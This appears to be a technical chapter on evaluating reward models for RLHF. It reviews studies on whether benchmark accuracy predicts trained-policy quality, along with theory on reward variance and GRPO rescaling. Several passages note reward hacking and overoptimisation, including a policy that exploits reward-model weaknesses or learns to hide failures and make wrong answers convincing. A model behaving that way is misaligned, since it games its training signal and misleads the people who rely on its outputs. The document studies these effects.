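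Aouad and colleagues' law covers comparisons chosen in advance, and in their simple model, their own design gains $3.3\sigma$ from a million of them. A developer who could choose each comparison after seeing earlier results could gain more. If the labels had no errors, a knockout tournament could find the best of a million responses with just under a million comparisons. That response would be about $4.9\sigma$ above the mean, much closer to the limit of $5.4\sigma$. Real labels contain errors, and a single mistake can eliminate the best response, so the developer would have to repeat the close comparisons.

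Fresh feedback is usually the most expensive of these options, because people have to keep labelling as long as the policy keeps changing. It also corrects only errors the labellers can detect. If the policy has learned to hide its failures or make wrong answers convincing, new comparisons from the same people will reward it for doing so.

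## Judging whether agreement scores predict the trained policy

A developer with several candidate reward models wants to know which will train the best policy without training a policy on each. Running RewardBench 2 on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters takes only about eight minutes, according to Malik and colleagues. To test whether such a quick measurement predicts policy quality, researchers train copies of the same starting policy, each with a different reward model, then correlate the reward models' agreement scores with the quality of the resulting policies.

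Studies comparing agreement scores with policy quality use two kinds of correlation, both of which run from −1 to 1. Pearson's measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how closely the two rank orders match. Squaring Pearson's correlation gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in policy quality that a straight-line fit to the agreement scores explains, so even a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of that variation unexplained.

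### Ten reward models with different amounts of noise

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al.) trained ten versions of an 8-billion-parameter reward model on about 105,000 comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each version served once as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. The study then optimised a chat model against each reward, separately using best-of-1,280 sampling and *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, run here without a KL penalty.

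For each pairing, they measured how much of the available gain the proxy delivered:

$$\text{share of the gain} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $J$ is the average gold reward and $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ is the policy that the same training produces when it uses the gold reward directly. If training on the gold reward raises the average from 2 to 4 and training on the proxy raises it to 3.5, the share is 75%.

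The Spearman correlation between accuracy on RewardBench pairs and this share was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different shares. The researchers also tested the simplest rule a developer might follow, picking the most accurate reward model. This rule did much better than guessing but often missed the best policy. It scored 1 point when its choice led to the best policy, 1/2 for the second best, 1/3 for the third best, and so on. It averaged 0.63 for best-of-$n$ and 0.52 for PPO, while a random choice among nine reward models would average 0.31.

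These correlations are not precise to two decimal places. In a later test of KL penalties, the researchers repeated the unpenalised PPO condition with the same reward models and got a Spearman correlation of 0.48 instead of 0.61, a difference the paper doesn't explain. A penalty of 0.05 raised it to 0.67, but the rule of picking the most accurate model did worse, falling from 0.52 to 0.40. Two runs of apparently the same condition differed so much that it's hard to say whether the penalty makes accuracy more informative.

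Random label flips are also an unusually simple source of error. In another version of the best-of-$n$ experiment, the reward models differed in how much of the data they were trained on, from one tenth to all of it. Accuracy predicted the outcome much less well for these models than for models of different sizes trained on the same data. The researchers suspect this was because the models trained on different amounts of data had such similar accuracy.

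Accuracy also didn't predict which reward models would suffer from overoptimisation. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold reward hardly fell however hard the researchers optimised against the proxy. But it fell for nearly every proxy when the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped, even though some proxy-gold pairings had similar accuracy in both cases. Independent, normally distributed noise wouldn't produce this fall.

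### Designing a more predictive test

Developers can make a test somewhat more predictive by including more responses per prompt. When Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on two responses per prompt, its correlation with the outcome was 0.635 for best-of-$n$ and 0.642 for PPO. With five responses, these rose to 0.656 and 0.671. The best measure they tried, a newer rank correlation called $\xi$, reached 0.677 and 0.688. These gains are small given that the two-response figure for best-of-$n$ varied by about 0.04 between random draws of test responses.

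The comparison above gives the five-response test more data. When the researchers held the total number of responses fixed, adding responses per prompt was still generally better than adding prompts, though less so for large test sets. However, human labellers need several comparisons to rank five responses. With a fixed number of simulated, noisy comparisons, more responses per prompt improved predictions of best-of-$n$ results but made no significant difference for PPO.

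The choice of responses to compare also matters. For best-of-$n$, the most predictive pairs contain a middling response and a poor one, while for PPO they contain a very good response and a middling one. The researchers attribute this difference to PPO pushing the policy further, so that by the end it mostly produces responses that the gold reward ranks highly, and the proxy has to be right about those. Taking the test responses from the model being optimised, instead of from other models, didn't consistently help.

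The type of prompt used to measure accuracy also matters, at least for best-of-$n$. Accuracy on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with the outcome on maths prompts, while accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts correlated with it at between 0.24 and 0.34. A developer who wants a better maths policy should therefore not rely on a general average. Under PPO this pattern disappeared, and maths accuracy correlated at only 0.15 with the maths outcome. The researchers suggest that different types of prompts influence one another during PPO training.

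Expected calibration error barely predicted the outcome, with a correlation of 0.17 for best-of-$n$ and 0.06 for PPO. However, the experiment had little chance of showing an effect of calibration, because the scale of the scores doesn't affect which response best-of-$n$ selects or, without a KL penalty, which policy has the highest average reward. With a penalty, a badly scaled reward could seriously harm the trained policy unless the developer retunes $\beta$.

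### Human votes on nine policies

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, judged the trained policies by human votes instead of a gold reward. They chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. For each of 8,000 prompts, they sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had every reward model score them. They paired each reward model's top-scored response, as the chosen one, with a response of randomly drawn rank, as the rejected one. They trained nine copies of the Llama model with DPO, each on the pairs from one reward model. Over six days in September 2024, users of Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons between these nine policies and three untrained models.

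The researchers had also tested the reward models on 16,038 earlier votes from the same website, a dataset now known as PPE Preference. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on individual votes, how well it ranked the 20 chat models that wrote the responses, and the Arena score of the policy trained with it.

| Reward model | Accuracy on votes | Ranking of 20 chat models (Spearman) | Arena score of the policy |
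|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
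| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best policy leads the starting policy by 38 points, which means people would prefer it about 55% of the time. Four of the nine reward models brought no measurable improvement, even though the researchers had picked them from among the leaders.

Of the measures based on human votes, accuracy predicted the Arena scores best. Its Pearson correlation with those scores, calculated from the table, is 0.71, but it drops to 0.28 without the two Athene models. Several of the researchers had also worked on Athene. Accuracy on questions with checkable answers has a correlation of 0.60 with the Arena scores when averaged over five benchmarks, and 0.75 on the maths benchmark alone. Nine reward models are too few to tell which of these measures is the best predictor.

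A reward model's accuracy at ranking the 20 chat models had almost no relation to the outcome. Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the chat models most accurately but had the lowest accuracy on individual votes. This is possible because a ranking of models averages over hundreds of comparisons, so many random mistakes cancel, but DPO learns from individual pairs, where each mistake becomes a wrong label.

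Accuracy on votes also has a weakness, since a rule that always prefers the longer response gets 59.8% of the votes right, a higher share than three of the nine reward models. One of those three, OffsetBias, still produced the fourth-best policy. Adjusting the Arena scores for length and formatting made accuracy on votes slightly less predictive but left accuracy on checkable answers as predictive as before.

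A reward model's score in its weakest category predicted the trained policy's Arena score better than its average across categories did. The researchers put each reward model's scores for six kinds of prompts, such as coding and instruction following, on a common scale and took the lowest. For accuracy, the correlation between this lowest score and the Arena scores peaked at 0.80. They suggest that the policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. This is plausible, but they tried several measures and many ways of combining the categories on the same nine policies, so the best correlation is likely higher than it would be on new data.

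RewardBench rank correlated negatively with the outcome, so a developer choosing among these nine would probably have done worse by picking the RewardBench leader than by picking at random.

Frick and colleagues also looked for signs of overoptimisation by drawing *best-of-K curves*. They sampled 32 responses to each question with a checkable answer and calculated how often the response the reward model scored highest among $K$ was correct, for each $K$ from 1 to 32. The curve eventually falls if the reward model overrates some wrong answers. For responses from Claude 3 Haiku, InternLM2-7B-Reward's average over the five benchmarks fell from a peak of 56.5% to 46.2% at $K = 32$. Yet training with this reward model produced the third-best policy. The researchers note that DPO in this set-up learns from a fixed set of responses, and they think the curves may be more useful for training methods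 with a higher risk of overoptimisation.

### Higher scores that brought no further gain

Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO on 17 reward models they had built, which differed in starting model, comparisons and training settings. They deliberately included some bad ones trained on flipped preferences. Each run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open chat model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. They judged each policy by its average on nine benchmarks, where the starting policy scored 54.1. They also tested each reward model with best-of-16 sampling on seven benchmarks. Because the two sets of benchmarks differ, the last two columns of the table aren't directly comparable.

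| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good ones, matched to the policy | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Weak, matched | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Very weak, matched | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Worst, matched | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two trained only on Skywork comparisons | 65.8 and 67.1 | 49.2 and 50.0 | 58.5 and 57.0 |

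"Matched" reward models came from the same line of Tulu models as the policy, and their training comparisons included the kinds of prompts used in PPO. Among the twelve matched models, RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results have a Pearson correlation of 0.88, but nearly all of that correlation comes from the difference between the three bad reward models and the nine good ones. Among the nine good ones, the correlation is −0.26, and the reward model with the second-lowest score, 55.5, produced the best policy of all. Other benchmarks did not separate these nine well either. The correlations range from −0.44 to 0.12 for RM-Bench, the first RewardBench and the two halves of Frick and colleagues' benchmark.

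The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores and the best best-of-16 results of all 17, but they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points under PPO. They started from a different model than the policy did, though the mismatch was small because the Tulu and Llama Instruct models share a base model. When reward models were trained on the same comparisons with the same settings, starting from Llama Instruct gave a score of 69.5 and starting from Tulu gave about 59 to 60. The policies trained with them reached 56.4 and about 60, respectively. The gap remained with a weaker KL penalty, and the researchers don't establish what causes it.

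The evidence on mismatched prompts is weaker. It comes from two reward models trained only on the Skywork comparisons. Their best-of-16 results were also lower than those of nearly all the good matched models, so they may simply have been worse reward models for these tasks.

The practical lesson for a developer is to train a new reward model on the same kind of data as a high-scoring one, starting from the developer's own policy or a close relative of it, instead of downloading the high-scoring model. However, Malik and colleagues tested only one policy, and human votes on Frick and colleagues' policies don't show the same pattern. InternLM2-7B-Reward, from a different family, improved the Llama policy by 26 points, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, from the policy's own family, didn't improve it. That experiment used DPO, where the reward model only has to label responses from the starting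 policy.

Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each training run, across a range of settings. This is fair to each reward model, but it hides any damage later in training, which might have distinguished the nine good reward models from one another.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) studies *generative reward models*, which are language models that write out a comparison of two responses before naming the better one. Such a model can pick the better response through bad reasoning. For example, it might correctly prefer a sympathetic answer to a cold one, but only because the sympathetic answer has bullet points. If the reward model usually decides this way, a policy trained on it may learn to write bullet points.

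Researchers began with two generative reward models of almost equal accuracy. On three tests, RRM-32B got 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1% of pairs right, and Qwen3-14B got 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2%. They used each to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with PPO. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside benchmarks.

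The two models differed in their reasoning. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for every pair and then check whether each reward model's explanation identified the same decisive points. On the first test, HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had explanations that failed this check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. The researchers' *fidelity score*, the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the explanation are right, was 30.6% for RRM-32B and 44.5% for Qwen3-14B on this test.

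They then compared policies trained on seven generative reward models by their average score on eight benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, the Pearson correlation with that average was 0.37 for accuracy and 0.95 for fidelity. The difference is much smaller without the collapsed run. The last two columns of the table give the correlations for the other six reward models, calculated from the published scores.

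| Test | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still predicts better than accuracy on every test, but accuracy is no longer a poor predictor. The collapse matters because a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have expected it. But it happened in one training run, and reasoning may not be the only explanation. The other six reward models were closely related to the policy, since they were Qwen3 models of 8 or 14 billion parameters or versions the researchers had trained further.

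The best evidence for fidelity comes from two of those further-trained versions with 8 billion parameters. One was rewarded for correct verdicts, and the other for correct verdicts that also had sound explanations. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on all three tests, but the second had a fidelity score 4 to 8 points higher, and the policy trained with it averaged 59.7, compared with 57.6 for the first. Another pair fits less well, because training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone lowered its fidelity by 4 to 8 points, yet the resulting policy averaged 59.4, slightly better than the 59.1 from the original.

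The fidelity score also depends on which reasons Gemini labels as correct. In a check on 53 examples, its judgements agreed closely with people's. But when Gemini 3 Pro was tested as a reward model, it had by far the lowest rate of unsound explanations, as would be expected, since it had written the reference explanations and did the marking. The score can't be used for an ordinary reward model, which outputs a number and no explanation.

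### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Reward models | Optimiser | Outcome | Correlation with agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, with flipped labels | Best-of-1,280 | Gold reward | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | The same 10 | PPO | Gold reward | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 popular ones | DPO | Human votes | 0.71 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113, very varied | Best-of-16 | 7 benchmarks | 0.87 |
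| Malik and colleagues | 17, very varied | PPO | 9 benchmarks | 0.72 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 generative ones | PPO | 8 benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |

Much of the disagreement comes from how varied the reward models were. Suppose that policy quality $q$ rises in a straight line with accuracy $x$, apart from some unrelated variation $u$, so that $q = a + bx + u$. The correlation is then

$$r = \frac{b\,s_x}{\sqrt{b^2 s_x^2 + s_u^2}},$$

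where $s_x$ and $s_u$ are the standard deviations of $x$ and $u$. If $r$ is 0.8 for a varied set of reward models, it is only 0.32 for a set whose accuracies are a quarter as spread out, although each extra point of accuracy is worth just as much as before.

This accounts for part of Malik and colleagues' result. Restricting the comparison from the twelve matched reward models to the nine good ones cuts the standard deviation of their scores from 18 points to 6, which alone would reduce the correlation from 0.88 to about 0.5. The actual correlation was −0.26, which suggests that the benefit of a higher score also levels off, although with nine models the rest of the drop could partly be chance.

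Frick and colleagues' negative result for RewardBench has a similar explanation. They chose high-scoring models, which removed most of the variation that the benchmark was good at detecting. The remaining variation may partly reflect how far each developer had tuned for the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench matched less closely for outside models than for their own, which hints at such tuning. Across their 17 varied reward models, scores on the first RewardBench and accuracy on human votes have a correlation of 0.94, so the two tests conflict only when the models compared cover a narrow range of scores.

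The optimiser determines which of the reward model's mistakes can affect the policy. Best-of-16 selects only from the starting policy's responses, so the reward model's task is much the same as in the test. The same is true of DPO when the training responses come from the starting policy. Under PPO, the policy can reach responses that no test included. Accordingly, accuracy predicted best-of-$n$ results better than PPO results in the two studies that tried both methods. Accuracy also doesn't measure how widely the reward model spreads the scores of the policy's responses, which Malik and colleagues, citing Razin and colleagues, identify as another factor.

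A test also predicts best when it resembles the outcome. Frick and colleagues took the votes for both the test and the outcome from the same website, which helps to explain why accuracy on votes predicted the outcome well in their study. The choice of outcome can even change which policy looks best. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, the 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on verdicts alone raised the policy's score on WildBench, a test of everyday requests, from 72.8 to 84.3, but lowered its score on the 2025 questions of a maths competition from 67.6 to 58.3. A single average of eight benchmarks does not show this trade-off.

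Finally, most of these samples are very small. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.71 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. With seven, a correlation of 0.37 has an interval from about −0.5 to 0.9, so Lai and colleagues' low figure for accuracy is compatible with the higher ones elsewhere. A single extreme case can also have a large effect on the correlation. For all 17 of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the correlation is 0.72, but it drops to 0.21 without the worst reward model. Wen and colleagues have 90 pairings, but these come from only ten reward models and aren't independent, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be with 90 independent pairings.

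### What accuracy is good for

Accuracy is still a reasonable measure. In the largest of these experiments, which is also the most favourable to accuracy, the RewardBench 2 scores of 113 reward models had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results. Malik and colleagues had to choose a fairly weak policy for this test, because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that the choice of response made little difference. The reward model's accuracy may therefore matter less on easy tasks when the policy is stronger.

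Accuracy is also good for ruling out bad reward models. On RewardBench 2, random guessing scores about 25%. The matched reward model that scored 22.1 left the policy where it started, at 54.2, and the one that scored 6.1, which mostly preferred wrong answers, lowered the policy to 38.0. The policy gained a little over 2 points with the reward model that scored 41.4, and 5 to 7 points with those that scored 49.8 or higher. A policy can't learn to produce good responses from a reward model that doesn't recognise them, though the exact thresholds probably depend on the policy and the benchmark.

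A developer can therefore use accuracy to reject weak candidates, and for best-of-$n$ it is also a reasonable way to rank the rest. For PPO, a lead of a few points is a poor reason to choose one decent reward model over another. It makes more sense to check whether each candidate is related to the policy, whether it was trained on similar prompts, and how well it does on its weakest category.

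## Checking how far apart the reward places responses

Accuracy may predict PPO results poorly because it depends only on which of two responses scores higher, while PPO also depends on the size of the gap. PPO is a *policy-gradient* method, which samples responses from the policy and adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average score fastest. When the scores are close together, each adjustment is small. A reward model can therefore order every pair correctly while the policy trained on it improves very slowly.

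### The same order with different gaps

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The policy stores an adjustable number for each one, its *logit* $\theta_y$, and converts the logits into probabilities by taking exponentials and rescaling them to sum to one. The derivative of the average score with respect to a response's logit is then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_y}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] = \pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

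where $\bar r$ is the average score under the current policy.

If both responses start with a probability of one half and a reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, the average score is 0.5 and the gradient for the better response is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. If another reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the gradient is $0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$. Both models have perfect accuracy, but the second produces a gradient one-fortieth as large. With exact gradients and very small steps, the policy reaches 90% on the better response after 8.3 units of training time under the first model and 332 under the second.

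With a KL penalty, a narrow gap also limits how strongly the final policy favors the better response. At $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy under the second model gives the better response only 60% of the time, compared with almost 100% under the first.

A developer could fix this example by multiplying the second model's scores by 40. But one multiplier can't fix a reward model whose gaps are wide on some prompts and narrow on others, or whose widest gaps involve responses that the policy hardly ever produces. *Reward variance* takes both into account:

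$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-\bar r)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses drawn from the policy. In the example, where the policy gives the better response half the time, the variance is 0.16 for the first reward model and 0.0001 for the second. The variance also depends on the policy. If the policy initially gives the better response only once in a thousand times, the first model's variance falls to 0.0006 and its gradient to 0.0008, which is smaller than the second model's gradient when the policy gives the better response half the time.

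### Three theorems about slow training

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves three results about $t_\gamma$, the time policy-gradient training needs to raise the average true reward on a prompt by $\gamma$. All rewards lie between −1 and 1.

Their first theorem is that low reward variance makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is. If $V$ is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, then

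$$t_\gamma \ge \frac{C}{V^{1/3}},$$

where $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. A thousandfold fall in variance raises this minimum time tenfold.

The proof divides the responses into those that score within $c$ of the average and those that score further away. The nearby responses add at most an amount proportional to $c$ to the gradient. The distant ones have a total probability of at most $V/c^2$ by Chebyshev's inequality, which limits their contribution too. Setting $c = V^{1/3}$ balances the two limits, so the gradient is at most proportional to $V^{1/3}$. A small initial gradient would matter little if it soon grew, so Razin and colleagues also show that the variance grows at a rate at most proportional to $V^{4/3}$. This keeps the policy near its starting point for a time proportional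 to $V^{-1/3}$.

For a *tabular* policy, which has a separate logit for every response, the power improves from 1/3 to 1/2. This matches the two-response example, where a 1,600-fold fall in variance made training 40 times slower. The theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

The second theorem says that a perfectly accurate reward model can be a much slower guide than one that gets almost every pair wrong. Let $y^+$ be a response whose true reward is more than $\gamma$ above the starting average. For any tabular starting policy $\pi_0$ and any number $T \ge 1$, there are reward models $\hat r$ and $\hat r'$ with

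$$\text{accuracy}(\hat r) = 1,\quad t_\gamma \ge c_1 T \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{accuracy}(\hat r') \le \frac{2}{|\mathcal Y|},\quad t_\gamma \le \frac{c_2}{\pi_0(y^+)},$$

where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of possible responses and neither constant depends on $T$. To build $\hat r$, put all the responses in the correct order but squeeze their scores into an interval of width $1/T$, which makes the variance at most $1/T^2$. To build $\hat r'$, give $y^+$ a score of 1 and all other responses scores near zero, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, $\hat r'$ orders at most 0.2% of pairs correctly, but the policy still moves quickly to $y^+$.

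This result is about the speed of training. The truly best response still scores highest under $\hat r$, whereas $\hat r'$ leads to $y^+$, which only has to be better than average. A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so it gives no reason to prefer inaccurate models.

According to the third theorem, which reward model is better depends on the starting policy. For two good responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $\hat r_1$ give 1 to $y_1$ and −1 to everything else, and let $\hat r_2$ do the same for $y_2$. If the policy starts with a reasonable probability on $y_1$ and at most $1/T^2$ on $y_2$, then $t_\gamma$ has a fixed upper limit under $\hat r_1$ but grows at least in proportion to $T$ under $\hat r_2$. Swapping the two starting probabilities reverses the result. The proof uses the first theorem, which applies because a response that the policy almost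 never produces adds almost nothing to the variance. The two kinds of starting policy have the same average true reward, so a difference in initial true reward does not explain the result.

### Experiments with Pythia

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward and Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, as the policy. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold reward. Across the five, the share of prompts whose responses came from the policy ranged from 100% to 0%, and the remaining prompts had responses from other language models. They built a sixth model with perfect accuracy and low variance by multiplying the gold reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts.

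| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers first scaled each model's scores to a standard deviation of 1 over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. A variance of 0.630 therefore means about 63% of the variation in scores was between responses to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, which can't help the policy choose among responses to a given prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) makes a similar point about language-model judges, whose high overall agreement can hide a weak signal within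 each prompt.

They trained the policy with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's score with the average score of the other samples for that prompt. They used two samples per prompt, so the comparison was the gap between the two scores. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy, measured on both kinds of response, had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Gold reward rose clearly more slowly with the perfectly accurate, low-variance model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

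Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give another reason why a wrong score can speed up training. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has 0.6 and 50%, and a bad one has 0 and 49%. Under the true reward, the gradient is 0.145 for the mediocre response and 0.007 for the best one, so the policy first moves towards the mediocre response. Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay there arbitrarily long. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score keeps the policy from being drawn to it.

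The Pythia experiment is weaker evidence against accuracy than its correlations suggest. Among the five trained reward models, variance and on-policy accuracy have a 0.999 correlation, so those models can't show which one matters. Only the sixth model separates them, and it was designed to give almost no signal on half of the prompts. With only six models, a correlation of 0.83 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.0. In four variants of the experiment with a smaller policy, variance still predicted the rise in the learned reward well, but not the rise in the gold reward.

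| Set-up | Variance and learned reward | Variance and gold reward | On-policy accuracy and gold reward | Variance plus accuracy and gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, scores scaled differently | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, another gold reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, another starting policy | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

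The combined measure did best in all five set-ups, though only narrowly in the last. In that set-up, the five trained reward models had nearly the same variance, so variance could predict little.

### Public reward models on six policies

Razin and colleagues also trained six starting policies with four public reward models. The table gives the gain in gold reward after two epochs. From left to right, the reward models' RewardBench scores are 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4.

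| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

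The best reward model varies with the policy, as the third theorem shows it can. But the top-ranked model on RewardBench was the best for four of the six policies, so a developer who picked it would have done reasonably well.

Variance alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a reward model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and always produced the largest rise in its own score, but it produced the smallest gain in gold reward for four of the six policies. It was also the least accurate of the four reward models on the policies' own responses. For Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance produced a slightly larger gain in gold reward than the others.

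### Where accuracy matters more than variance

These results cover short training runs. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer on an inaccurate reward model, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. Accurate models also reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. High variance is therefore most useful to a developer who plans to stop training early, and can be harmful in longer runs.

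The theory is also simplified. All three theorems assume exact gradients, which would require summing over every possible response, whereas real training estimates them from a few samples. The second and third also assume a tabular policy, in which learning about one response doesn't directly change the logits of others. In a neural network it can, because similar responses share parameters.

Best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

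### Optimisers that rescale the scores

Multiplying every score by the same constant raises the variance, but it didn't change the trends in Razin and colleagues' preliminary experiments. They point out that when the gradient is small, noise can dominate an estimate of it made from samples, and multiplying the scores increases that noise too.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO, instead rescales the scores of each prompt's sampled responses by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. In the two-response example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 become +1 and −1, and so do 0.51 and 0.49. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two samples, only the sign of the difference between the scores remains.

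Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards keeps narrow gaps from weakening the updates, but it also gives full weight to gaps that are mostly error. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's updates has a lower bound inversely proportional to the reward variance. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out the division improved both quality and diversity when the reward was a Bradley–Terry-style model, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise.

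Rescaling also can't help with good responses that the policy rarely produces. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of a GRPO update still depends on how evenly the samples split between right and wrong. The update is multiplied by 0.5 when four of eight samples are right, by 0.33 when one is, and by zero when none are. If the policy answers correctly 5% of the time, about two-thirds of eight-sample groups contain no correct answer, and the policy learns nothing from them.

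Another option is to train only on prompts whose responses the reward places far apart. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance in predicted preferences gave a final win rate of 37.0% on a chat benchmark, compared with a peak of 36.5% when training on all the data.

In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) replace the reward scores for each prompt. The new scores have the highest variance possible without changing the average, going beyond the scale's limits or reversing the order of any two responses. If four equally likely responses score 0.60, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, the new scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The paper reports faster training than with ordinary GRPO. But the method widens the gap between the middle two responses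 from 0.10 to 1, the largest the scale allows, even if the original gap arose by chance when the reward was fitted.

### Gaps between equally good responses

In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the source of the variance in reward matters more than its size. Gaps between good and bad responses help the policy, while gaps between equally good ones reward it for something irrelevant. In one example, the prompt was to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah both won titles that year, but the Skywork V1 reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, who didn't win one, −18.8, slightly above Farah.

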